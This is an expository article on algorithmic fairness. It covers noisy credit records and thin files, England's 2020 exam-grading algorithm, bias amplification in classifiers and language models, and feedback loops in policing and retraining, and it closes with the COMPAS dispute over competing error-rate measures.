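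The argument rests on a short derivation. Suppose a person's record equals their true quality plus random noise. Within a group, let V be the variance of true quality and N the variance of the noise. The best straight-line estimate starts at the group's mean and moves part of the way towards the person's record. The fraction it moves is the covariance of quality and record divided by the variance of the record, which is V ÷ (V + N). This fraction is the record's reliability, r, so:

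estimate = r × record + (1 − r) × group mean

The value of r ranges from 0, when the record is worthless and everyone in the group gets the same estimate, to 1, when the record is perfect and the group doesn't affect the estimate.

Two loan applicants each have a record of 700, and the lender requires an estimate of at least 650. One comes from a group with a mean of 600 and a reliability of 0.8, so her estimate is 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 600, or 680. The other comes from a group with a mean of 500 and a reliability of 0.5, so his estimate is 0.5 × 700 + 0.5 × 500, or 600. The lender accepts her and refuses him. The table separates the effect of the lower mean from that of the noisier record.

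| Group mean | Reliability | Estimate for a record of 700 | Record needed to reach 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.8 | 680 | 662.5 |
| 600 | 0.5 | 650 | 700 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 660 | 687.5 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 600 | 800 |

Either disadvantage alone would leave him at or above the cutoff, but together they put him 50 points below it. He would need a record of 800 to pass.

The lender has made no statistical mistake, since the estimates are calibrated for both groups and people in the applicant's group with a record of 700 do have an average true quality of 600. But the lender underestimates an applicant whose true quality is 700, because records like his are unreliable. The same adjustment raises the estimates of people whose records are below their group's mean. Noise therefore bunches a group's estimates around its mean, so fewer people pass when the cutoff is above that mean and more pass when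 it is below.

### If the model cannot see the group

US law forbids lenders to use race in a credit model. If nothing else in the file reveals an applicant's group, the model has to apply one formula to everyone, and both applicants get the same estimate. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to the group with the higher mean, and true quality has a standard deviation of 80 in both groups. The reliabilities above then imply noise with a standard deviation of 40 in the larger group and 80 in the smaller. The best single straight-line formula gives anyone with a record of 700 an estimate of about 676, so both applicants pass.

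Using a single formula for both groups greatly helps good applicants from the smaller group. If the noise follows a bell curve, an applicant from that group whose true quality is 700 has an 11% chance of passing when the lender sees the group and a 66% chance when it doesn't. An equally good applicant from the larger group has a 79% chance under the single formula. The gap remains because noisier records more often make a good applicant look bad. They also more often make a weak applicant look good, so about 20% of applicants from the smaller group with a true quality of 600 would now pass, compared with 5% of equally weak applicants from the larger group. The score is also no longer calibrated, since people in the smaller group with an estimate of 676 have an average true quality of only 600.

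A model can often detect unreliable records without knowing anyone's race. A credit file shows how many accounts a person has and how long they have had them. A flexible model can learn that files with a single account predict poorly, and move its predictions for those applicants towards the average for such files. This puts people with little credit history at a disadvantage, whatever their race.

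### Thin credit files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much this matters in US mortgage lending. They linked credit reports on 50 million anonymised consumers, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records and a marketing database. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and classed applicants in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards or car loans, within two years.

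They then tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

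Blattner and Nelson tried several formulas that should have closed the accuracy gap if its cause were the majority setting the pattern, as in the hospital example. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, the most flexible using 219 items from the credit report. They fitted separate models for each group, then reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally, but neither step had more than a negligible effect on the gap. The separate models relied on much the same items in much the same way, which suggests that late payments and large balances mean similar things for everyone.

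The difference came from people's credit files. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes later behaviour harder to predict. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, notes in its account of the study that files with little credit history and one or two blemishes were especially hard to judge.

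Differences in the make-up of credit files explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and a similar share for low-income ones. Most of the rest came from people with no recorded default. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often omit, did not narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson say less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict, but their evidence is only suggestive.

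To estimate the effect on lending, the researchers built a model in which lenders use a version of Phelps's formula to combine the credit score with other information. The model required an estimate of how much lenders know about applicants. The researchers based this estimate on the extra loans that banks approve shortly before inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in poorer areas. Defaults on these loans show how risky borderline applicants are. If these applicants are much riskier than the average borrower, lenders must be good at telling risky applicants from safe ones.

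In Blattner and Nelson's model, the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. About 35% of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with more than 50% of others. When Blattner and Nelson made the scores equally precise for both groups and changed nothing else, the minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half of the gain came from lenders refusing fewer minority applicants who were good risks.

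The effect was much smaller for low-income applicants, whose approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also let lenders identify bad risks they had been approving. The paper's main finding, that noise accounts for about half the difference in approvals, therefore holds only for minority applicants. It also depends on assumptions, including that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and adjust for it. Lenders who could not do so would move their estimates for minority applicants less far towards the group's mean.

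The study does not imply that the remaining gap is due to prejudice. Borderline minority and non-minority borrowers defaulted at similar rates, 6.9% and 6.3%. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the borderline minority borrowers would have defaulted less often than the non-minority ones. The groups also differed in average default risk, and the researchers deliberately left the causes of that difference, such as discrimination at work, unchanged.

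A fairer formula cannot solve the problem by itself, because a reliable borrower and an unreliable one with identical thin files will still get the same score. A lender could lower its cutoff for thin files, but it would then accept more borrowers of both kinds. Lenders need new information to tell the two apart. In a further simulation, Blattner and Nelson removed everything lenders knew beyond the credit score, and the gap in wrongful refusals widened.

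Young adults inevitably have short credit histories, but racial differences in credit scores barely narrow with age. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (2025) found that the average score for White people was 97 points higher than for Black people at age 30 and 92 points higher at age 60.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled the summer 2020 school exams in England because of Covid-19. Pupils still needed A-level grades, which largely decide university places, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved in each subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. The estimates were generous and would have raised the share of grades at A or A* (the highest grade) from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Ofqual therefore used a statistical model that, in larger classes, discarded the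 teachers' grades and kept only their rankings.

The model started from the grades that a school's pupils had achieved in the subject over up to three previous years. It then adjusted them according to how well the current class and its predecessors had done in earlier exams, mostly at age 16. In simplified form, for each grade:

predicted share = past share + (share expected for this class − share expected for past classes)

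Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry pupils got an A, and the earlier results of this year's class suggested that 5 percentage points more would. The model would give As to 15% of the class. In a class of 20, those would be the three pupils the teacher ranked just below any who got an A*. A brilliant pupil at a school with no recent A* was unlikely to get one, because her own earlier results affected her grade only through the class average. If a school usually had a few failures, someone at the bottom of the ranking could fail without having sat an exam.

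This is an extreme version of the pull to the mean. A pupil's own record determined her rank, but her school's past results largely determined the grade for each rank. Small classes had too few past results to be reliable, so Ofqual gave pupils in classes of about five or fewer their teachers' grades, and used a blend of teachers' grades and statistical predictions for classes of up to about 15. This was statistically reasonable, but it let small classes benefit from teachers' generous grading, and private schools tend to have more small classes. By Ofqual's figures, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

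When pupils received their results on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Most were lower by one grade, and about 3% by two or more. The teachers had been generous, and national results were slightly above those of 2019, so this doesn't mean that 39% of pupils would have done better in an exam. The clearest losers were strong pupils at schools with weak past results. Their number can't be worked out from averages, because nobody had taken the exams that would have identified them.

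Many pupils lost university places within hours. They protested outside the education ministry, lawyers prepared challenges, and members of the governing party joined the criticism. Appeals offered little help because only schools could make them, and they mainly concerned errors in the data, not a pupil's ability. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system on 11 August. Six days later the government and Ofqual withdrew the English model's results and gave each pupil the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, and universities had to find room for students they had turned away the week before.

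## How can a small bias in the data grow?

Ofqual's model carried past differences between schools into the next year's grades. Some models produce a wider gap between groups than their training data contained, which researchers call bias amplification. It can happen within a single training run. It can also build up over successive models, if each model's predictions influence the records used to train the next.

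### From 60/40 to 100/0

A photo archive might use software to tag hospital staff as doctors or nurses. In its hand-tagged pictures, 60% of the women are nurses and 40% are doctors, and nothing visible distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. If the software must choose one tag for each woman, it is most accurate when it tags them all as nurses, because that tag is right 60% of the time. The share of women tagged as nurses then rises from 60% to 100%.

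The software could instead report a 60% probability of "nurse" for each picture. Over 1,000 pictures, these probabilities add up to 600 nurses and 400 doctors, as in the data. Choosing tags at random in the same proportions would also preserve this split, but only 52% of the tags would be right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Random choice may be acceptable for photo tags, but few people would want a bank to choose randomly between identical loan applicants.

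Cutoffs can widen gaps in the same way. With the 10% cutoff in the earlier loan example, if everyone in one group has a 9% risk and everyone in another has an 11% risk, the lender approves all of the first group and none of the second. A gap of two percentage points in risk becomes a gap of 100 points in approvals. In real groups, scores vary and overlap, so the effect is smaller, but an audit of the scores alone would miss it.

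Text generators can fall anywhere between these extremes. They usually draw each word at random from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour likely words. At a temperature of 1, a 60/40 pattern stays 60/40. At 0.5, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them, which gives 69/31. Near 0, it almost always picks the likelier word. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), on language models that write by filling in blanks, measures such changes with the equation

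logit s = α + β × logit b

Here b is the model's own probability that a story has a female protagonist, s is the share of its finished stories that have one, and the logit of p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A slope β of 1 preserves the model's probabilities, and a larger slope makes the majority larger. The temperature of 0.5 in the example above corresponds to a slope of 2.

*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) found that the same trained image generator could amplify or reduce a bias depending on the settings used to sample pictures from it. A developer may therefore be able to reduce amplification without retraining the model.

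### Cooking photographs

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known early measurement. It used imSitu, a dataset of photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. In the training pictures of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men, but the trained model identified only 16% of the cooks in new pictures as men. For serving food or drink, the men's share fell from 40% to 12%.

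The average amplification was 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up at least 70% of the training examples. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. The team also developed a correction that adjusts all the predictions together to keep each activity's gender ratio close to the one in the training data. It cut the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, though men still made up only 20% of the predicted cooks.

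In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed that the 2017 measure mixed up two errors. A model may guess that there is a keyboard because it sees a man, or guess that a person is a man because it sees a keyboard. In COCO, another photo dataset that the 2017 team had used, 70% of the people pictured with keyboards were men, compared with 83% in the model's predictions. Yet the model predicted keyboards in too few of the men's pictures. The increase came from its guesses about gender, which a developer could leave out if the product didn't need them.

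A poorly placed cutoff accounted for most of the average amplification in COCO. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, but the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cutoff until the two shares matched, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The 2017 correction had reduced it only to 0.021. They also warn that fairness measures can vary considerably between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, so one run is weak evidence.

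*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which deals with automated marking of pupils who are learning English, uses a simpler measure:

amplification = gap between groups in the predictions − gap between groups in the labels

Suppose human markers give high scores to 40% of English learners and 50% of other pupils, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the software gives high scores to 35% and 55%, the gap is 20 points, so the amplification is 10 points. An amplification of zero would mean only that the software reproduces the markers' gap, whether or not that gap is fair.

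### When training amplifies and when it doesn't

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested when amplification occurs in controlled experiments. They created two groups of images by inverting some of them, like photographic negatives, and varied how strongly inversion correlated with the class the model had to predict. There was no amplification when the two were unrelated, because there was no bias to amplify. As the bias in the data increased, amplification generally grew, but it shrank again as the correlation approached its maximum.

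The models amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Inversion is easy to detect, so the models used it as a shortcut early in training. They quickly became accurate on images that fitted the pattern but stayed inaccurate on those that didn't. When the researchers swapped the roles, making the class easy to recognise and the group hard, the models dampened the bias early in training. A credit model might amplify bias, since it can be easier to infer a person's group from their postcode than to predict from their file whether they will repay. But the experiments covered only images, with two classes and two groups.

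As the models grew larger, their accuracy kept improving, but amplification first fell and then rose. Very small models relied on the easy signal, while very large ones had room to use both signals. Greater accuracy therefore did not guarantee less amplification, which weakens an argument in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. In that paper, a standard model trained on the COMPAS court data widened the racial disparity in those data by 20.58%. The paper infers that COMPAS itself probably amplifies bias at least as much, because such models predict better than COMPAS does. The inference may be correct, but confirming it would require testing COMPAS.

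*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a model can learn the majority's pattern first. A large majority accounts for most of the total error, so training first moves towards a model that fits only the majority. A model that fits everyone may be close by, but it would reduce the total error only slightly more, so training approaches it very slowly.

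The researchers tested this on an image task in which the minority made up about 3% of the data. They first trained a network on the majority alone and then continued with all the data. The network needed an average of 469 further passes through the data to reach the solution that accounted for everyone, even though the two solutions' weights differed by only 0.6%. Developers often stop training after a few hundred passes. In the earlier example of patients' visits to the doctor, by contrast, a single formula could not fit both groups however long training lasted.

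However, longer training does not always reduce amplification. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares one model trained on everybody with separate models for each group. For example, if the separate models have errors of 4 and 5, and the shared model has errors of 4 and 7, the gap has grown from 1 to 3. The paper's theory, which covers simplified models, predicts that the gap can grow even when the groups are the same size, and that stopping training early can sometimes prevent this. Hall and colleagues likewise saw amplification rise slightly at the end of training. Developers therefore have to measure the gap at several stages of training, which requires knowing each person's group.

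Evidence on language models is similarly mixed. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares several models' answers with real-world data on subjects such as health and pay. The models exaggerated between 15% and 44% of the differences between groups and reversed some others. In US survey data, members of minorities were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana than otherwise similar members of the majority, but one model's answers implied the opposite. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that language models exaggerate the gender imbalance of many occupations when they create fictional workers. Both studies compare models with the world, not their training text, so some of the exaggeration may already have been in the text.

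### Two districts and one patrol

The errors described so far can arise from a single training run. Bias can also grow through repeated use, because a model's decisions can determine what the next model learns. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple example in which one officer patrols one of two districts each day. The police record a crime only if the officer is there to find it, and the chance of visiting a district equals its share of all recorded crimes.

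Suppose the two districts have the same true crime rate, but the file starts with 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. The officer spends about 60% of days in A and so finds about 60% of new crimes there. On average the initial skew doesn't grow, but nothing corrects it, so the file stays near 60/40 however long this continues. A's long-run share varies randomly, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the file had started with only three crimes in A and two in B, the standard deviation would be 20 points, and luck in the first few weeks could permanently set the pattern.

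If the true rates differ, patrols concentrate on one district. Let n be the number of recorded crimes in a district and λ the chance that a visit uncovers one. The probability that the next recorded crime is in A is

nₐλₐ ÷ (nₐλₐ + n_bλ_b)

The officer goes to the higher-crime district more often and finds more crime on each visit, and both raise that district's share of future patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that even with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the district with 11%. Patrolling in proportion to crime would send the officer there on 52% of days.

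The feedback loop can be very slow. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes, the model's average path reaches a 60/40 split after about 14,000 recorded crimes, but takes more than three trillion to reach 90/10. If the rates are 10% and 20%, about 9,000 recorded crimes are enough for a 90/10 split. The loop also runs faster if the software discards old records, because each new record then carries more weight.

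Ensign and colleagues simulated the process with figures from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and their true rates, estimated from surveys of drug use, were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The first district should therefore have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation eventually sent every patrol there. A third district had only seven recorded incidents, although its estimated rate was 2.36 a day.

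Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the data no matter where the officer is. If reports match the true rates and count as much as the officer's discoveries, the lower-crime district in the 10% and 11% example settles at 46.4% of patrols, close to its fair share of 47.6%. With rates of 10% and 20%, it gets 27% instead of 33%. The dramatic result therefore applies mainly to offences that the public seldom reports, such as drug use.

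Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes the officer finds. The software keeps each one with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, it keeps 10% of the crimes found in A and 90% of those found in B. When the true crime rates are equal, the file gains crimes from both districts at the same rate (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), so the original skew fades. When the team applied this method to the records fed into PredPol, a commercial policing program, it also brought simulated patrols close to the correct shares, though the results remained noisy. But the method assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is, so it cannot correct arrest records if police are stricter in one district than in the other.

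The extra patrols go to different neighbourhoods in different cities. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime records from Baltimore to simulate PredPol and two simpler methods that send police to recent hot spots. All three produced feedback loops. PredPol's bias grew faster, but PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average than the simpler methods. Over 300 simulated days, patrols mostly shifted towards White neighbourhoods, especially the city centre.

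### Predictions that change the outcome

In the patrol model, predictions change only the records, not crime itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that also influence the outcome, and calls them performative. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely.

A hypothetical bank lends to two groups. If both were charged the same interest rate, 6% of one group and 4% of the other would default. The bank instead charges more to the group with the higher predicted risk, which makes its members more likely to default, and less to the other group, which makes its members less likely to default. For each point that a group's predicted default rate is above or below the 5% average, its actual rate ends up half a point higher or lower than it would be at equal interest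 rates. The first model predicts 6% and 4%, and when the bank sets interest rates using those predictions, the default rates become 6.5% and 3.5%. A model retrained on the new data predicts those figures, which leads to default rates of 6.75% and 3.25%. With further retraining, the rates settle at 7% and 3%. The final model is perfectly calibrated, but the gap between the groups has doubled from two points to four.

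In symbols, let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. Each retraining chooses the θ that fits best on the data produced by the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably smooth and curved loss functions, retraining always converges to a single stable model if

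ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that one model fits the data clearly better than the others. β is the upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Retraining settles down if people and records change only slightly when the model changes. In the bank example, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds.

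If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle on a stable prediction. For example, a forecast of a clear road might attract enough drivers to jam it, while a forecast of a jam might keep them all away. A model retrained each day on the previous day's traffic would then alternate between the two forecasts forever.

### Users who leave

A group can also shrink in the data because a product serves it badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the process with a simple equation:

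users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

When a system makes more errors for one group, a smaller share of that group keeps using it. For example, a speech recogniser might attract 1,000 new users from each of two groups every round, and lose a share of each group's users equal to its error rate for that group. If the error rate is 20% for the first group and 50% for the second, the first levels off at 5,000 users (1,000 ÷ 0.2) and the second at 2,000. The second group then supplies only 29% of the next training data, and the retrained model may make even more errors for it.

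Small chance differences can start this process. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size, with a model that was initially about equally accurate for both. Random fluctuations gave one group a slight lead, and in most runs the other group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. A training method that gave extra weight to badly predicted cases, without using information about group membership, kept accuracy at about 80%.

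The team also trained autocomplete systems for writing tweets on different mixtures of African-American and Standard American English, and asked 1,000 people whether they would keep using them. The answers provided realistic departure rates for the simulation. However, the participants were copying tweets assigned to them in one dialect or the other, and may not have written that way themselves.

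### Models trained on model output

If people post photographs with automatic tags, the next tagging model may learn from its predecessor's mistakes. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Taori and Hashimoto derive a limit on how far the resulting bias can grow. Let m be the number of new human-labelled examples in each round, k the number labelled by the current model, and δ the most by which a model's bias departs from that of its training data. If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, total amplification can never exceed

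((m + k) ÷ m) × δ

If the model labels 80% of new examples, the multiplier is 5, so a model that exaggerates a bias by one percentage point could drift at most five points from the original data, even after thousands of rounds.

That limit doesn't help if the first model already exaggerates the bias greatly. Taori and Hashimoto returned to the imSitu photographs and selected activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. Most of the increase therefore came from the first training run, before any feedback. In activities where most of the people were men, the predictions also shifted further towards men.

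By contrast, the predicted share of dogs barely changed in an experiment where half the images showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, it rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models made 80% of the labels, and by 0.3 when they made 50%. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the models' uncertain predictions, which roughly matched the mix in the data, like those of the random tagger in the hospital example. The models also became more accurate as the dataset grew, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the small increase in bias.

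The method of generating text mattered too. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early language model, on data that included its own output. When they drew words roughly according to the model's probabilities, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When they searched for the most likely text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. With the search method, the share of toxic passages fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, compared with 23% in the original data. Feedback can therefore make an uncommon feature rarer, whether it is desirable or not.

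*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies language models trained repeatedly on artificial biographies. Gaps between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of model collapse appeared. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can follow when models learn from their own output. The gaps widened even while the models' perplexity, a standard measure of how well they predict text, was improving. The effect was strongest when models kept training on text they had generated.

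### What came from real life

The studies of repeated use combined real data with artificial rounds of feedback.

| Study | Real material | Simulated or staged part |
|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues | Oakland incident counts and drug-use estimates | Patrols and the crimes they found |
| Baltimore policing study | Crime records from 2019–2020 | 300 days of patrols |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Credit records | Applicants changing their details to get a better score |
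| Hashimoto and colleagues | Ratings of autocomplete systems | Users leaving over many rounds |
| Taori and Hashimoto | Labelled photographs and web text | People posting model-made labels and text online |
| *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* | Biographies and trained language models | The repeated use of model-written text |

Developers seem to take the risk seriously. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation system because they feared it would end up in the system's training data. The watermarking was a precaution and doesn't measure how much bias such a loop would add.

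Feedback loops in deployed systems are hard to detect because an accurate forecast can lead to the same records as a self-reinforcing one. In both cases, police send more patrols to a district and record more crime there. A police force could distinguish the two cases by sending some patrols to districts chosen at random, or by comparing its records with surveys asking residents what crimes they have experienced.

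## When is a difference between groups unfair?

Bad labels, thin records and feedback loops can produce a gap between groups, but a gap doesn't by itself show that a score is unfair. The groups may really differ in the outcome that the score predicts, and there are several reasonable ways to compare their results. In 2016, a news organisation and a software company used different measures to judge the same defendants' scores, and reached opposite conclusions about whether the scores were fair.

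### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company that sold it, called scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores with arrests over the next two years. It counts both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that both attract more interest from supervision agencies.

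| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

Among people whom police did not rearrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones. Among those they did rearrest, it had failed to flag White defendants far more often than Black ones. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

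Northpointe pointed to the last row. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, and a score has predictive parity if its PPV is the same for every group. COMPAS came close, with PPVs of 63% and 59%, so a judge could read a flag in much the same way whatever the defendant's race. In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias on this basis. ProPublica answered that this was the point of view of the product's customers, who are mainly judges. A defendant whom the score has wrongly marked as a future criminal sees it very differently.

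Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as a prediction of reoffending. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the gap widened, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as White ones to be flagged. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious problem, a data-processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and PPVs in the table are therefore too high, but the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were the basis of ProPublica's case.

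### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a group has N people, and let p be its base rate, the share who will reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The number of reoffenders is pN, and the score flags all of them except the share it misses, so there are pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. PPV is the share of flags that are correct. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

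FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain the dispute. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

For example, suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 500 people will reoffend. The score correctly flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 233 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 47%. In the other group, 300 will reoffend. The score correctly flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 20%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and reoffenders are equally likely to be missed. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group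 with the higher base rate.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the score makes no mistakes. It applies to the scores themselves as well as to yes-or-no flags. Chouldechova cites Kleinberg and colleagues, who showed that when base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot have both the same average for reoffenders in each group and the same average for non-reoffenders in each group.

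ProPublica replied that it had allowed for base rates. When it compared people with the same age, sex, criminal history and later record of reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Among people who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants before adjusting for such factors, and 1.72 times as high afterwards. So criminal history doesn't explain the whole gap, but the score may still be calibrated. An imperfect but calibrated score gives higher values to the group with the higher base rate, even among people with the same outcome. Unless the recorded factors account for the whole difference in base rates, some of the gap will remain after adjusting for them.

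ProPublica also calculated how much a flag raises the odds that someone will reoffend. A flag multiplied the odds by 2.23 for White defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants, so it carried less information about Black defendants. Flagged Black defendants were still more likely to reoffend, at 63% against 59% for flagged White defendants, because Black defendants had higher odds to begin with. ProPublica took the ratios to mean that flagged White defendants were more likely to reoffend, although these percentages come from its own table.

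### What equal error rates would require

Because of this identity, a court has to let the groups differ in at least one of false positive rate, false negative rate or PPV. Chouldechova calculated that if Broward County kept the PPV equal and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level, the score would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%.

She thought it could be better to let the PPV differ. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, setting both error rates to 30% in both groups would make 70% of flags correct in one group and 50% in the other. A court could get close to this by using a different cutoff for each group. Two defendants with the same score would then be treated differently because of their race.

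Such a step is worth considering because errors can take away people's freedom. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, then at ProPublica's false positive rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve an average of 2.6 months longer than White defendants who would not. Among reoffenders, the difference is 2.4 months.

In their review *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues argue against equalising between groups, using lung cancer risk scores as an example. Doctors use these scores to decide who should have a CT scan, and the recommended threshold is a 2% risk. In principle, the expected benefit of a scan at that threshold equals its expected harms, which include false alarms and complications from biopsies. A typical person is therefore better off being screened only if their risk is above 2%.

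In data from a large US screening trial, 74% of Black people were above the risk threshold, compared with 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian people. To screen every group at the White rate, doctors would have to raise the threshold to about 2.6% for Black people and lower it to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people. A Black patient with a 2.4% risk would then miss a scan worth having, and an Asian patient with a 1.4% risk would get one more likely to do harm.

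Equal false negative rates have the same drawback. At the 2% threshold, the score misses 44% of Hispanic, 28% of Asian, 13% of White and 10% of Black people with lung cancer. Bringing every group's rate to about 15% would take thresholds from 1.1% for Hispanic people to 2.3% for Black people. Coots and colleagues conclude that designers should judge an algorithm by its effects on people's lives, and that equalising a statistic can leave members of every group worse off.

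Comparing error rates can still reveal a problem. The official US criteria for lung cancer screening rely on age and smoking history, and earlier studies found that they missed a larger share of Black than of White people with the disease. The risk score misses a larger share of White people, though the two sets of figures come from different populations. In this case, the unequal errors were a sign that the criteria measured risk badly, and a better estimate of risk helped more than a quota would have.

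The argument is also weaker in a courtroom. A patient who has a scan bears most of its harms and gets most of its benefits, so one threshold can serve each patient's interests. Detaining a defendant harms the defendant for the benefit of other people, however high the defendant's risk, so how to distribute mistakes becomes a question of justice between people.

### Calibrated to what?

Northpointe's defence and the lung-cancer argument both depend on the score predicting the right thing. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other. A score calibrated to arrests will average 30% in the first group and 20% in the second. It will pass the calibration test, as the hospital's cost score did, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate.

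Chouldechova raises this problem with her own analysis. According to FBI figures she cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people with no recorded reoffense in the Broward data may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, every measure in the dispute could be misleading, including ProPublica's false positive rates.

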